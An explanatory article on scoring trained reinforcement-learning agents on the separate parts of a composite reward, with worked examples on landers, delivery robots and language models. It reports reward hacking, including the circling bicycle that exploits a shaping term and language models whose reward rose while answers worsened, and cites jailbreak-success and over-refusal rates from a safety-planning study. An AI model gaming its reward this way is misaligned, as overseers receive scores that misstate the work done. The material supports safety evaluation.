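# Scoring a trained reinforcement-learning agent on the separate parts of its reward

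## Why does one training reward contain several objectives?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Designers often build the reward from several objectives. For example, someone who wants a warehouse robot to finish its rounds, keep clear of people and save battery power will usually write a term for each goal and train the robot on their sum. After training, an analyst can still run the agent and total each term separately.

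A safety analyst would want a separate collision score because it can distinguish agents that earn the same total reward in very different ways. For example, one robot might work carefully and slightly slowly, while another works fast and occasionally collides with something, but saves enough time to make up for the collision penalty.

### A lander, its policy and its return

In Lunar Lander, a simple simulated control task, the agent has to land a spacecraft in the middle of a landing zone using as little fuel as possible. At each time step, the simulator gives the agent the state, which consists of the craft's position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn, and whether its legs touch the ground. In the version that Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, the agent then takes one of four actions: firing the main, left or right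 engine, or doing nothing. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. A rollout is one recorded run of the policy, here from the start of the descent to touchdown or crash. For a language model, a rollout is one complete response.

The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the value that Juozapaitis and colleagues chose, a landing bonus of 100 points that is 200 steps away counts as about 13 points now. Discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Many environments involve chance, and often the policy does too, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the rollouts that the policy could produce.

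MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list nine terms in the lander's reward. There is a bonus for landing, a penalty for crashing, and a cost each for the main engine and the side engines. The other five are shaping terms, small rewards that steer the agent towards an upright angle, a position over the pad, a low velocity, and ground contact with the left leg and with the right. They write a composite reward of this kind as

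R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

where s is the state, a the action, each Rᵢ a reward component and wᵢ its weight.

The weights determine how much of one component is worth giving up for another. In Juozapaitis and colleagues' version, a safe landing brings +100 and a crash −100, so crashing instead of landing lowers the return by 200 points. Ignoring discounting and the shaping terms, a policy that crashes on one more flight in every hundred loses an average of 2 points per flight. If its riskier descent saves more than 2 points' worth of fuel each time, it still has the higher return, and training will favour it. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight leaves the policies in the same order. A component with a large weight can still have little effect on the agent's choices if its value is nearly the same whatever the agent does.

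Each component in the weighted sum may be a non-linear function of the state, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, so a collision penalty can jump from zero to its full size at a set distance. The weighted sum is only one form of aggregation, the general name for any rule that turns the components into one number.

### Why designers add the terms up

Standard algorithms improve a policy by comparing outcomes, and any two outcomes can be compared if each is scored with a single number. If one lander touches down more gently and another burns less fuel, neither is better without a rule for trading one off against the other. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that there may be no single policy that maximises every component, so a designer who wants one policy needs a rule for trading the components off.

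Leaving an objective out of the reward is still a choice about how to trade it off against the others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an autonomous taxi between an airport and a university, which should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. A designer who trains the taxi on timeliness alone has in effect set the weights on safety and energy use to zero.

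Other terms are there only to make learning faster. A lander that received only ±100 at the end would have to fire its engines many times before it got any signal, and the signal would not indicate which firings had helped. Shaping terms, such as a reward for an upright angle, give it earlier feedback. Nobody wants an upright angle for its own sake, so when an analyst later reads the scores, it helps to distinguish the components that express a requirement from those that only help the agent learn.

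Extra terms serve the same purpose in language models. Many current methods sample a group of responses to the same prompt and push the model towards those that score above the group's average. If every response scores the same, the model learns nothing from the group. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) addresses this in a model that answers questions by searching for documents. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the reference answer (F1), then adds a bonus of 0.25 times the model's progress in retrieval, also measured from 0 to 1. The bonus separates responses whose answers tie. It is at most 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. However, an answer at 0.7 with full retrieval progress totals 0.95 and outranks a better answer at 0.9 with none.

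### What real rewards contain

Other environments also combine several terms in one reward, as Lunar Lander does with nine. Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot in the same family of test environments, has four: a reward for forward progress, a penalty for falling, a penalty for using its motors and a shaping term that discourages head movement. For the video game Dota 2, Juozapaitis and colleagues cite a reward that sums over ten types, including a player's net worth, kills, deaths and assists.

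Language models are now trained on composite rewards too. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which a checker verifies that a mathematical answer is correct and a second signal scores the response's format, length or style. In programming, unit tests check the code and a latency term rewards speed. One of the paper's brevity rewards is 1 for a response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 0 otherwise. A component's grader is whatever assigns its score, whether a program, a learned model or another language model acting as judge.

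Where no checker exists, designers use checklists. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas and scores each proposal on nine items, five of them primary, such as grounding and feasibility. Its stated aim is to give the primary items strict priority, on the grounds that weighted sums work poorly as the number of objectives grows. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets; otherwise, it is the number met out of all nine. With each item scored 0 or 1, a proposal that meets all nine earns 5, while one that fails only two primary items earns 7. The way the scores are combined can therefore work against the designer's priorities, even when every item is sensible.

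### Can one number express every objective?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. They define reward as a scalar, or single number, and hold that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

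In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021; journal version 2022) object that a weighted sum cannot select some sensible compromises. For example, three policies might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. Someone who wants a bit of both would choose the third. But with weights w and 1 − w, the third policy always totals 4, while the better of the other two always totals at least 5, so no weighting selects the compromise. A policy that chooses between the two extremes by coin toss averages 5 on each score, but every run is still either fast and unsafe or slow and safe. They add that no scalar can represent a strict priority order, in which any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in speed.

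Vamplew and colleagues' other objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects and so learns to use tools, persuade people and perhaps found a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They also argue that if an agent is built on several explicit objectives, people can find out, when something goes wrong, which trade-off it made and what a different one would have led to. They support this part of their case with argument and no experiments, but it is the reason for scoring a trained agent on the parts of its reward.

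Much of the dispute is about what it means for a reward to express a goal. In a weak sense, the reward only has to rank the desired policy highest. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable scalar reward then always exists, at least for a policy that takes one fixed action in each state. In the strong sense, the reward has to rank all policies as the designer would. They prefer the strong sense because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies determines which one training produces. They prove that if the reward depends only on the current state and action, a scalar can reproduce a multi-objective goal in this sense only when that goal is itself a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes following a strict priority order, raising whichever component is lowest, meeting as many thresholds as possible, and maximising one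 component subject to a minimum on another. Many safety requirements naturally take the last form.

Bowling and colleagues set out exact conditions for a scalar reward to represent a designer's preferences. The preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth about time, which fixes how much a preference between two futures changes when the same step comes before both. Goals with a limit can break the axiom of independence, according to which mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order. Suppose the taxi may have at most 2 near-misses per 100 trips on average:

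| Plan | Earnings per trip | Near-misses per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| Half A, half C | 3 | 1 |
| Half B, half C | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A is preferred to B because B breaks the limit. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures respect the limit, so the mixture containing B is preferred because it earns more. Maximising the average of a single reward cannot produce this reversal.

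The critics therefore have the stronger argument about what a scalar can express. Their proofs do not refute the larger hypothesis about intelligence, since an agent might acquire every ability that Silver and colleagues list while serving a goal that its designers could not state exactly. Vamplew and colleagues themselves accept that a scalar reward may suffice for abilities such as imitation. For a safety analyst, the practical concern is that a designer who needs a limit but trains on a weighted sum has replaced the limit with a penalty that gains on other objectives can outweigh. Somebody then has to check after training whether the agent keeps to the limit, and that check needs a standard from outside the reward. Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 has meaning only through the order in which it places behaviours.

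### Reward hacking

A reward can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward (the proxy) while doing worse at what the designers wanted (the true reward). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under it, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair if some policy π′ has a higher expected return than another policy π on the proxy but a lower one on the true reward.

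Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms cleaned. This pair of rewards is hackable, meaning that a change in policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can do this, even though the kitchen is still left out. However, leaving out a room is no longer safe once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards is then hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal.

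The definition of a hackable reward covers what could happen, so a hackable reward may still train a good policy. The definition applies equally to composite and simple rewards. Li and colleagues report language models whose total reward rose while their answers got worse.

"Post-training" is the stage of training in which developers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further, often by reinforcement learning on rewards like those above. "After training", by contrast, refers to the time when the policy is finished and its parameters no longer change. A component score from post-training describes a policy that is still adapting to that score, whereas a score taken after training describes the policy that people will use.

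## How can a trained policy be scored on one part of its reward?

To score a finished policy on one component, an analyst runs it many times and keeps a separate tally for each term of the reward. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy by switching off learning, so that its parameters stay the same throughout the test.
2. Run it from starting conditions like those it will meet in use, and keep every rollout, including the ones that go badly.
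3. At each time step, log the value of every component before multiplying it by its weight.
4. Sum each component over the rollout to get its component return.
5. Average the component returns over all rollouts, and report the uncertainty of each average.

A language model usually receives its scores once, at the end of a response, which leaves nothing to sum in step 4.

A frozen policy can still behave randomly, and training often adds more random actions for exploration. The test should include only the randomness the agent will still have when it is used. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, kept 5% random actions in their evaluation runs on a simple grid task. In a safety test of a robot that will no longer explore, accidents caused by such actions would unfairly count against the robot.

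Standard software does much of the logging. Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments from the Farama Foundation, includes Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Ant's reward is a bonus for staying healthy plus a reward for moving forward, minus a control cost for large actions and a contact cost for hard impacts. The environment returns these terms along with the total, and a tool such as PyTorch's *RewardSum* adds up each reward signal over an episode. For language models, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* and the manual of the training library Swift both describe logging a separate score for each reward function. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published guide (Verma, 2026), recommends checking the components first when reward rises while evaluation results fall. Training logs still cannot replace fresh runs of the finished policy.

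Logged components can also be wrong. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists several faults in earlier versions. The entry for control cost sometimes held the contact cost instead, or left out the weight, and the contact cost was always 0. An analyst can catch the control cost errors by checking at every step that the weighted terms add up to the reward the agent received. That check misses the contact cost error, because a cost that is wrongly 0 in both the log and the total still adds up. To catch it, the analyst has to cause a hard impact on purpose and check whether the contact cost changes.

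An entry's name can also mislead. The Farama Foundation's *mo ant* page describes a version of Ant that returns a list of scores instead of a total. It notes that the healthy bonus and the contact cost go into every entry, so the one labelled x-velocity measures more than velocity. mjlab's *Rewards*, a manual page for a robot-training library, explains that the library divides each term's sum by the length of the episode. The resulting rate is useful for comparing runs of different lengths, but a robot that collides once in a 50-second run gets a collision penalty one-fifth as large as one that collides once in a 10-second run.

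The usual measure of uncertainty in step 5 is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the component return divided by the square root of the number of rollouts. Another option is the bootstrap, which means drawing thousands of new sets of rollouts from the sample at random, with replacement, and reporting the range that holds 95% of the sets' averages. MacGlashan and colleagues used bootstrap intervals over 10 episodes from each of 10 trained policies. They were comparing training methods, so they needed to know how much the result varies between training runs. Assessing a single policy requires many rollouts of that policy, and a great many if the failure is rare.

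### Why the parts add up to the total

With a weighted-sum reward, the component returns account for the whole of the total. Take one rollout of T steps and write Gᵢ for the return of component i. The total return G is

G = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

The middle step only changes the order of addition. The left side adds up all the components at each time step and then sums over time steps, while the right side adds up each component over the whole rollout and then sums over components. The result is exact for every rollout, provided the analyst uses the same discount γ for the parts as for the total.

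To get from one rollout to the policy's average, take expectations of both sides. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, a property called linearity, so

E[G] = Σᵢ wᵢE[Gᵢ]

Linearity holds even when the components are dependent, so the formula still applies to a robot that collides mostly on the runs when it is also late. MacGlashan and colleagues prove the same result for the expected return from any state and action, and component value functions are based on that result.

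Only averages add up in this way. The worst total in a hundred runs is usually better than the sum of the worst component scores, because the worst collision and the worst delay seldom happen in the same run. The spread of the total also depends on whether low component scores tend to occur in the same runs.

### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 5 for a collision and loses 0.1 per time step. It can have at most one collision per run, and a collision does not end the run. Two trained policies both take 20 steps. Policy A always delivers but collides in 10% of runs. Policy B delivers in 95% of runs and never collides. Without discounting, their average scores are:

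| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Collision | −0.5 | 0 |
| Time steps | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total if a collision costs 50 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The totals are equal, and only the collision row shows that A hits something once in every ten trips.

The last row requires no new runs or retraining. A's collision rate is 0.1 whatever the penalty, so its total under a penalty of c is 8 − 0.1c, while B's stays at 7.5. A therefore scores higher than B if c is below 5 and lower if c is above 5. People who disagree about how bad a collision is can apply their own weights to the same logs.

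Re-weighting a term also scales its uncertainty. Over 100 rollouts, the standard error of A's collision term is 0.15 points at a penalty of 5 and 1.5 points at a penalty of 50. A's new total of 3.0 could easily be off by 2 points, but it would still be well below B's.

The calculation re-scores the behaviour that A and B learned under the old penalty, so it does not predict what training with the new penalty would produce. Retraining would also search through other policies. MacGlashan and colleagues list as a limit of their method that component predictions hold only for the policy the agent has learned. The best policy under the new penalty scores at least 7.5, because B does, but training may not find it. For example, a clumsy policy early in training might deliver in 40% of runs and collide in 60%. At a penalty of 5 it averages −1, which beats the −2 for standing still for 20 steps. At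 a penalty of 50 it averages −28, so the robot may well learn to stand still.

MacGlashan and colleagues met this problem in a harder version of Bipedal Walker that adds obstacles. A walker that moves at random is far more likely to fall than to make progress, so the penalty for falling can teach it to stand still. They gradually raised the weight on that penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training. The agent made more progress early and learned faster than one trained with a weight of 1 throughout.

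### Other tests that go by the same name

The delivery example scores one term over whole runs. People also use the phrase "evaluating on part of the reward" for starting the policy in an isolated subtask or applying a measure that was never in the reward, but the results of these three evaluations mean different things.

An isolated-subtask test starts the policy in the situation of interest. Suppose policy A meets a person in one run out of five and hits them in half of those encounters. Scoring the collision term over whole runs gives a rate of 10%, while a test that always starts the robot in front of a person gives 50%. Both figures are correct, and converting between them requires knowing how often encounters happen. The subtask test collects encounters more efficiently, but it depends on realistic starting states. If the robot normally comes round the corner at full speed and the test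 starts it from a standstill, the test may miss the collisions.

An analyst can also measure something that training ignored, such as how close the robot came to a person. Two policies with no collisions get the same collision score even if one passes people at 5 cm and the other at a metre. mjlab's *Metrics* describes a separate set of logged quantities for this purpose, which have no weight in the reward and do not affect training. A score used only for evaluation is called a held-out measure. Computing one after the runs are over requires the states and actions as well as the rewards, so all three are worth storing.

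Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) write in *RL-STPA*, a hazard analysis method for trained agents, that people can evaluate a trained agent on "different portions of the reward function". Their own test, on a simulated delivery drone, combines the other two approaches. It starts the drone at a fixed distance from an obstacle, with the target on the far side, and applies a custom penalty for flying too close. The training reward did not include a penalty for breaking the minimum separation until after this test. The test may well measure safety better than the original reward terms would, but its result is not part of the return that the drone was trained to maximise.

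### Gated, multiplied and clipped rewards

The linearity result depends on a weighted sum, and many rewards combine their parts in other ways. Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, trained language models to write a short hidden plan before each answer. The plan labels the user's prompt as benign, as a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model into harmful output) or as an attempt to extract protected text, and states whether the model will answer, refuse or deflect. Their reward includes a gate, a term whose value depends on the plan and the answer together:

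| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong plan | −0.5 | 0 |

A malformed plan scores 0 whatever the answer is. The full reward combines this gate with a weighted sum of five components covering safety, leaks, the plan, helpfulness and format.

A safe answer's effect on the gate's score depends on whether the plan is correct. Changing an unsafe answer to a safe one gains 4 points if the plan is correct and loses half a point if it is wrong, so the gate's average can't be calculated from separate averages for plans and answers. Suppose two models both write correct plans half the time and safe answers half the time. The gate averages +1 for the first model if its correct plans always come with safe answers, and −1.25 for the second if its correct plans always come with unsafe answers.

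The remedy is to treat the gate as a sixth term, so that the terms add up to the total, and to count how often each combination in the table occurs. This also shows that, oddly, the gate gives an unsafe answer a higher score than a safe one after a wrong plan. To reverse that, the separately weighted components have to score the safe answer more than half a point higher.

Jampani and colleagues also rescale each component within each batch of responses before combining them, so that no component dominates merely because its numbers are larger. The same response can then get different scores in different batches, so anyone comparing two trained models needs the scores from before the rescaling.

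Their main results are rates on 900 new prompts, 300 of each type, instead of the reward. They compared the gated reward with a weighted sum of the same components, using a model with 3 billion parameters. With the gate, jailbreaks succeeded on 11.6% of attempts, compared with 24.0% for the weighted sum, and the model refused 2.0% of harmless requests, compared with 11.0%. The leak rate was 0.36% with the gate and 1.0% with the weighted sum, but on 300 prompts that is about one leak compared with three, which is weak evidence by itself. The prompts were new to the model, but the judge's instructions and thresholds were the same as in training, so these rates are only partly held-out measures.

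Multiplied rewards raise the same difficulty. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant*, a four-legged robot's reward at each step is the product of a control factor, a movement score and a standing score. A robot that spent half its time lunging forward off balance (movement 1, standing 0) and half standing still (movement 0, standing 1) would average 0.5 on both scores but get no reward. The control factor is (4 + control score) / 5, which ranges from 0.8 to 1, so the worst control score lowers the reward by only a fifth.

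Clipping cuts a number off at a fixed limit, and its effect on the scores depends on which number is clipped. The Farama Foundation's Ant clips the contact forces inside the contact cost, so the terms still add up to the total. But every force beyond the limit gets the same penalty, so a hard impact and a much harder one can get the same contact score. If the total is clipped instead, the terms no longer add up to it. If the delivery robot's reward were capped at 1 per step, it would get 1 for a delivery whether or not it hit someone in the same step, because 10 − 5 is also above 1.

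The analyst can still re-weight all of these rewards, but only from the individual records, because the averages are no longer enough. The analyst has to recompute the combined reward for every step or response under the new settings and then average the results.

### Shaping terms

A badly chosen shaping term can change which policy is best. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To help it learn, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so without discounting the bicycle does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose agent behaved this way. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't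 punish it for driving away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The slides teach a result by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who traced such failures to shaping terms of the wrong form. The right form starts from a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

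F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, a step back now costs 3 extra points, and the loop forward and back totals −2. Over a whole rollout, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

Σₜ γᵗFₜ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

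The return of a correct potential-based term therefore carries no information about behaviour, and an analyst can leave it out of the reward profile. Other shaping terms belong in the profile under their own heading. If a robot earns a large return for progress but makes no deliveries, it is behaving like the circling bicycle.

Müller and Kudenko stress that the potential must also be 0 when a time limit cuts an episode short. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, γ is 1 and the robot starts 20 metres away. If the potential is set to 0 at the end, every run collects 20 shaping points. If it isn't, a robot that runs out of time 5 metres short collects only 15, so the shaping term favours some policies over others.

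### Estimating a component from old logs

A new run can be dangerous, as when an untried policy would drive a real vehicle among people. If logs of the same policy exist, the analyst can apply a new measure to them directly. Logs from a different policy need a correction, because they record what the other policy did.

The standard correction is importance sampling. It gives more weight to the logged rollouts that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For each rollout, the analyst takes the probability that the new policy π would have chosen each logged action, divides it by the probability that the old policy μ chose it, and multiplies these ratios together:

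ρ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate for component i is the average of ρGᵢ over the logged rollouts. Since ρ is the same for every component of a rollout, the component estimates still add up to the estimate of the total.

Suppose an old policy brakes 90% of the time when it meets a person, and a new one would brake half the time. In 1,000 logged encounters, one per run, the old policy failed to brake 100 times and collided in 20 of those runs. It never collided when it braked. Each run without braking gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so the estimated collision rate of the new policy is 20 × 5 / 1,000, or 10%. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 fresh runs of the new policy, because the estimate is based on only 20 collisions.

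The method quickly becomes less reliable as runs get longer. With ten such encounters in a run, a rollout in which the old policy never braked would get a weight of 5¹⁰, almost 10 million, and one rare event could determine the whole estimate. The method fails completely where the old policy never took an action that the new one would take. Data from a cautious old policy therefore provides little evidence about a bolder new one in the situations that matter most for safety.

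Another approach is to learn a component value function from stored data, as MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm does with a buffer of the agent's past experience. This avoids the exploding weights, but the learned values are predictions and can be obviously wrong. In Lunar Lander, the predicted return for crashing sometimes drifted above zero, although a crash can only lose points. MacGlashan and colleagues checked their predictions against the returns of actual runs, which isn't possible when new runs are too dangerous.

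## What do the parts reveal about a single decision?

Component returns show what a policy collects over whole runs, but they don't explain why it chose a particular action. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a car in a racing game that may have swerved to avoid an obstacle or to get closer to the goal. If it hit nothing, its collision score is zero either way.

A component value function can separate the two cases. It estimates how much of one component the agent will collect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy from then on:

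Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

By the linearity result, the weighted component values add up to the total value Q(s, a). Suppose two cars each choose between driving straight on and swerving, and their values, with the weights already applied, are:

| | Car A: straight | Car A: swerve | Car B: straight | Car B: swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Crash | −6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
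| Total | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The two cars have identical totals, but car A gives up a point of progress to reduce its expected crash penalty by 5, while car B swerves only to make faster progress. The value of driving straight is calculated as if the car departs from its policy for this one decision and then follows it again.

### Learning the values

Many algorithms already learn a total value, one step at a time. When an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is a next action. To split the value, MacGlashan and colleagues give the network one output per component and move each output towards its own target:

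rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

The algorithm then adds the outputs up, with their weights, to improve the policy. Training therefore still aims at the total.

An analyst can also fit component values to a frozen policy. The analyst runs the policy, calculates from the logs how much of a reward component was still to come at each time step, and trains a new network to predict that amount. The network can compare actions only if the logs include some that the policy would rarely choose.

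MacGlashan and colleagues fitted new networks in this way to predict the lander's landing bonus, using 2,000 rollouts from a trained policy. They had noticed that the agent's own predictions of the bonus went flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the bonus, and nothing in the state changes during that time. On 200 further successful landings, the correlation between predicted and actual returns over the last 25 steps was 0.52. Adding an input for how long the craft had been at rest raised the correlation to 0.996.

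### Which next action should the update assume?

The idea of separate values for separate rewards goes back at least to Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function, and a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum of the subagents' values. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent learns with an algorithm called Sarsa, but not if each one runs Q-learning on its own reward.

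The two algorithms differ in the next action a′ that they put into the update. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three choices:

| Method | Next action a′ in the update | What Qᵢ then estimates |
|---|---|---|
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | Component i under the exploring policy |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The action with the highest Qᵢ | Component i if the agent pursued nothing else |
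| drQ | The action with the highest total value | Component i under the policy that is best for the total |

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning, not to explain an agent's decisions. A component often depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn than the total. In one of their tests, an agent collects five fruits on a grid, and each possible fruit location has its own component. HRA clearly outperformed a standard method that used the same network. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the summed values generally don't lead to the optimal policy, and they accept a good policy in exchange for easier learning.

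That exchange is a poor one for a safety analyst. In a delivery robot trained with HRA, the collision value would assume that the robot will do whatever best avoids collisions, such as standing still, while the delivery value would assume that it will hurry to the door. No policy does both. With the weights included in the components, the sum can never be lower than the true value of the best policy, and is usually higher:

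Σᵢ max_π Qᵢ^π(s, a) ≥ max_π Σᵢ Qᵢ^π(s, a)

A reassuring collision value from HRA therefore shows only that some policy could avoid collisions from that state. The robot's own policy may not.

The values from drSARSA describe a real policy, but that policy includes exploration. Reducing exploration doesn't solve this, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn their values. Juozapaitis and colleagues took drQ from earlier work on teams of agents and proved that its component values converge to the correct ones for the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the values are stored in a table rather than a neural network, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

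Later methods for robots have mostly avoided HRA's assumption. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), on two-legged walking, criticises HRA for updating each component under a different policy and instead uses the next action of the actual policy. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², which uses the action with the highest summed value, as drQ does. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes learning a separate advantage for each component (how much better an action is than the policy's average) and summing the resulting policy updates.

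### Gold and treasure in CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the three methods in CliffWorld, a grid that includes cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), an upper treasure (+1) and a lower treasure (+15). An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff or a treasure. The best route goes around and along a range of cliffs to the lower treasure. Because the grid is small, they could calculate the exact component values of any policy and measure the error in the learned values.

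In results averaged over five training runs, drQ and drSARSA found the optimal policy, and their component values ended up almost exactly right. HRA failed at the task, and its values stayed far from those of the policy it was following.

The component values also revealed the cause. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent moved right into a wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Its treasure values were similar to those of the other methods, but it predicted gold for every action that didn't end the episode. Suppose the gold is five moves away and the agent can collect it once. With γ = 0.99, moving up to the treasure is worth 15. Bumping into the wall is worth 14.85 for treasure, which is still one move away, plus about 9.5 for gold, or 24.4 in all. But collecting the treasure ends the episode, so the agent can't collect the gold afterwards. It collected neither,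 because it made the same choice at every step.

### Explaining one choice over another

To explain why an agent chose action a₁ over a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the component values of one from those of the other:

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

The list of differences is called a reward difference explanation. Each positive entry is a reason for a₁, and each negative entry is a reason against it. Suppose a lander fires its main engine instead of doing nothing, and the differences are +8 for crash, +3 for landing, −4 for fuel and −2 for angle. These add up to +5, so firing the engine is 5 points better overall.

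A list of many components is hard to read, so a minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to two sets of reasons. The positive set is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 6, so the crash term is enough by itself. The negative set shows why every reason in the positive set is needed. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs what remains of the positive set after its smallest reason is removed. Removing the crash term leaves 0, so one disadvantage is enough, and by definition the set contains the larger one, fuel.

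If the crash difference were +5, it would no longer outweigh 6, and the positive set would also need landing. Without landing, the remaining 5 points would outweigh fuel alone but not fuel and angle together, so the negative set would include both.

The short version can hide a safety problem. In the original example, it leaves out the angle term of −2, and it would do the same if that −2 stood for passing too close to a person. An analyst who cares about one component should check its entry in the full list.

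In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that shaping terms almost entirely determined the choices of the drQ and drSARSA agents. Near the landing pad, where crashing should matter most, the minimal explanation consisted of the terms for velocity and distance to the pad. A correct potential-based term would have a value of −Φ(s) for every action, so the difference between any two actions would be zero. The large differences mean either that these terms did not have that form or that the agents had learned the terms' values incorrectly.

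The HRA agent crashed because it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine. Its differences show that it did this to avoid the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some of its values were also impossible, such as large positive predictions for a velocity term that can only subtract points. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the network. Adam produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates made them larger.

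### Large values with little influence

A robot that sets the force on each joint has infinitely many possible actions, so comparing them in pairs is impractical. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for such tasks. SAC trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. The adapted version, SAC-D, estimates a value for each reward component. SAC also rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, and SAC-D treats this bonus as one more component.

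SAC keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate to counter a tendency to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made SAC-D pessimistic, so it instead takes all component values from the network with the lower total. CAGrad, a further addition, adjusts the updates when components would push the shared network in conflicting directions.

Across eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC overall, although its results varied more. A version with neither change did significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D with CAGrad was also slower, completing 26 training steps per second on the harder version of Bipedal Walker, compared with 174 for SAC.

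SAC-D did badly on the four-legged Ant without CAGrad. MacGlashan and colleagues attribute this to large errors in predicting failures that end an episode, which are rare in Ant even before training. A well-trained agent also rarely crashes, so its crash value may be among the least accurate of its component values.

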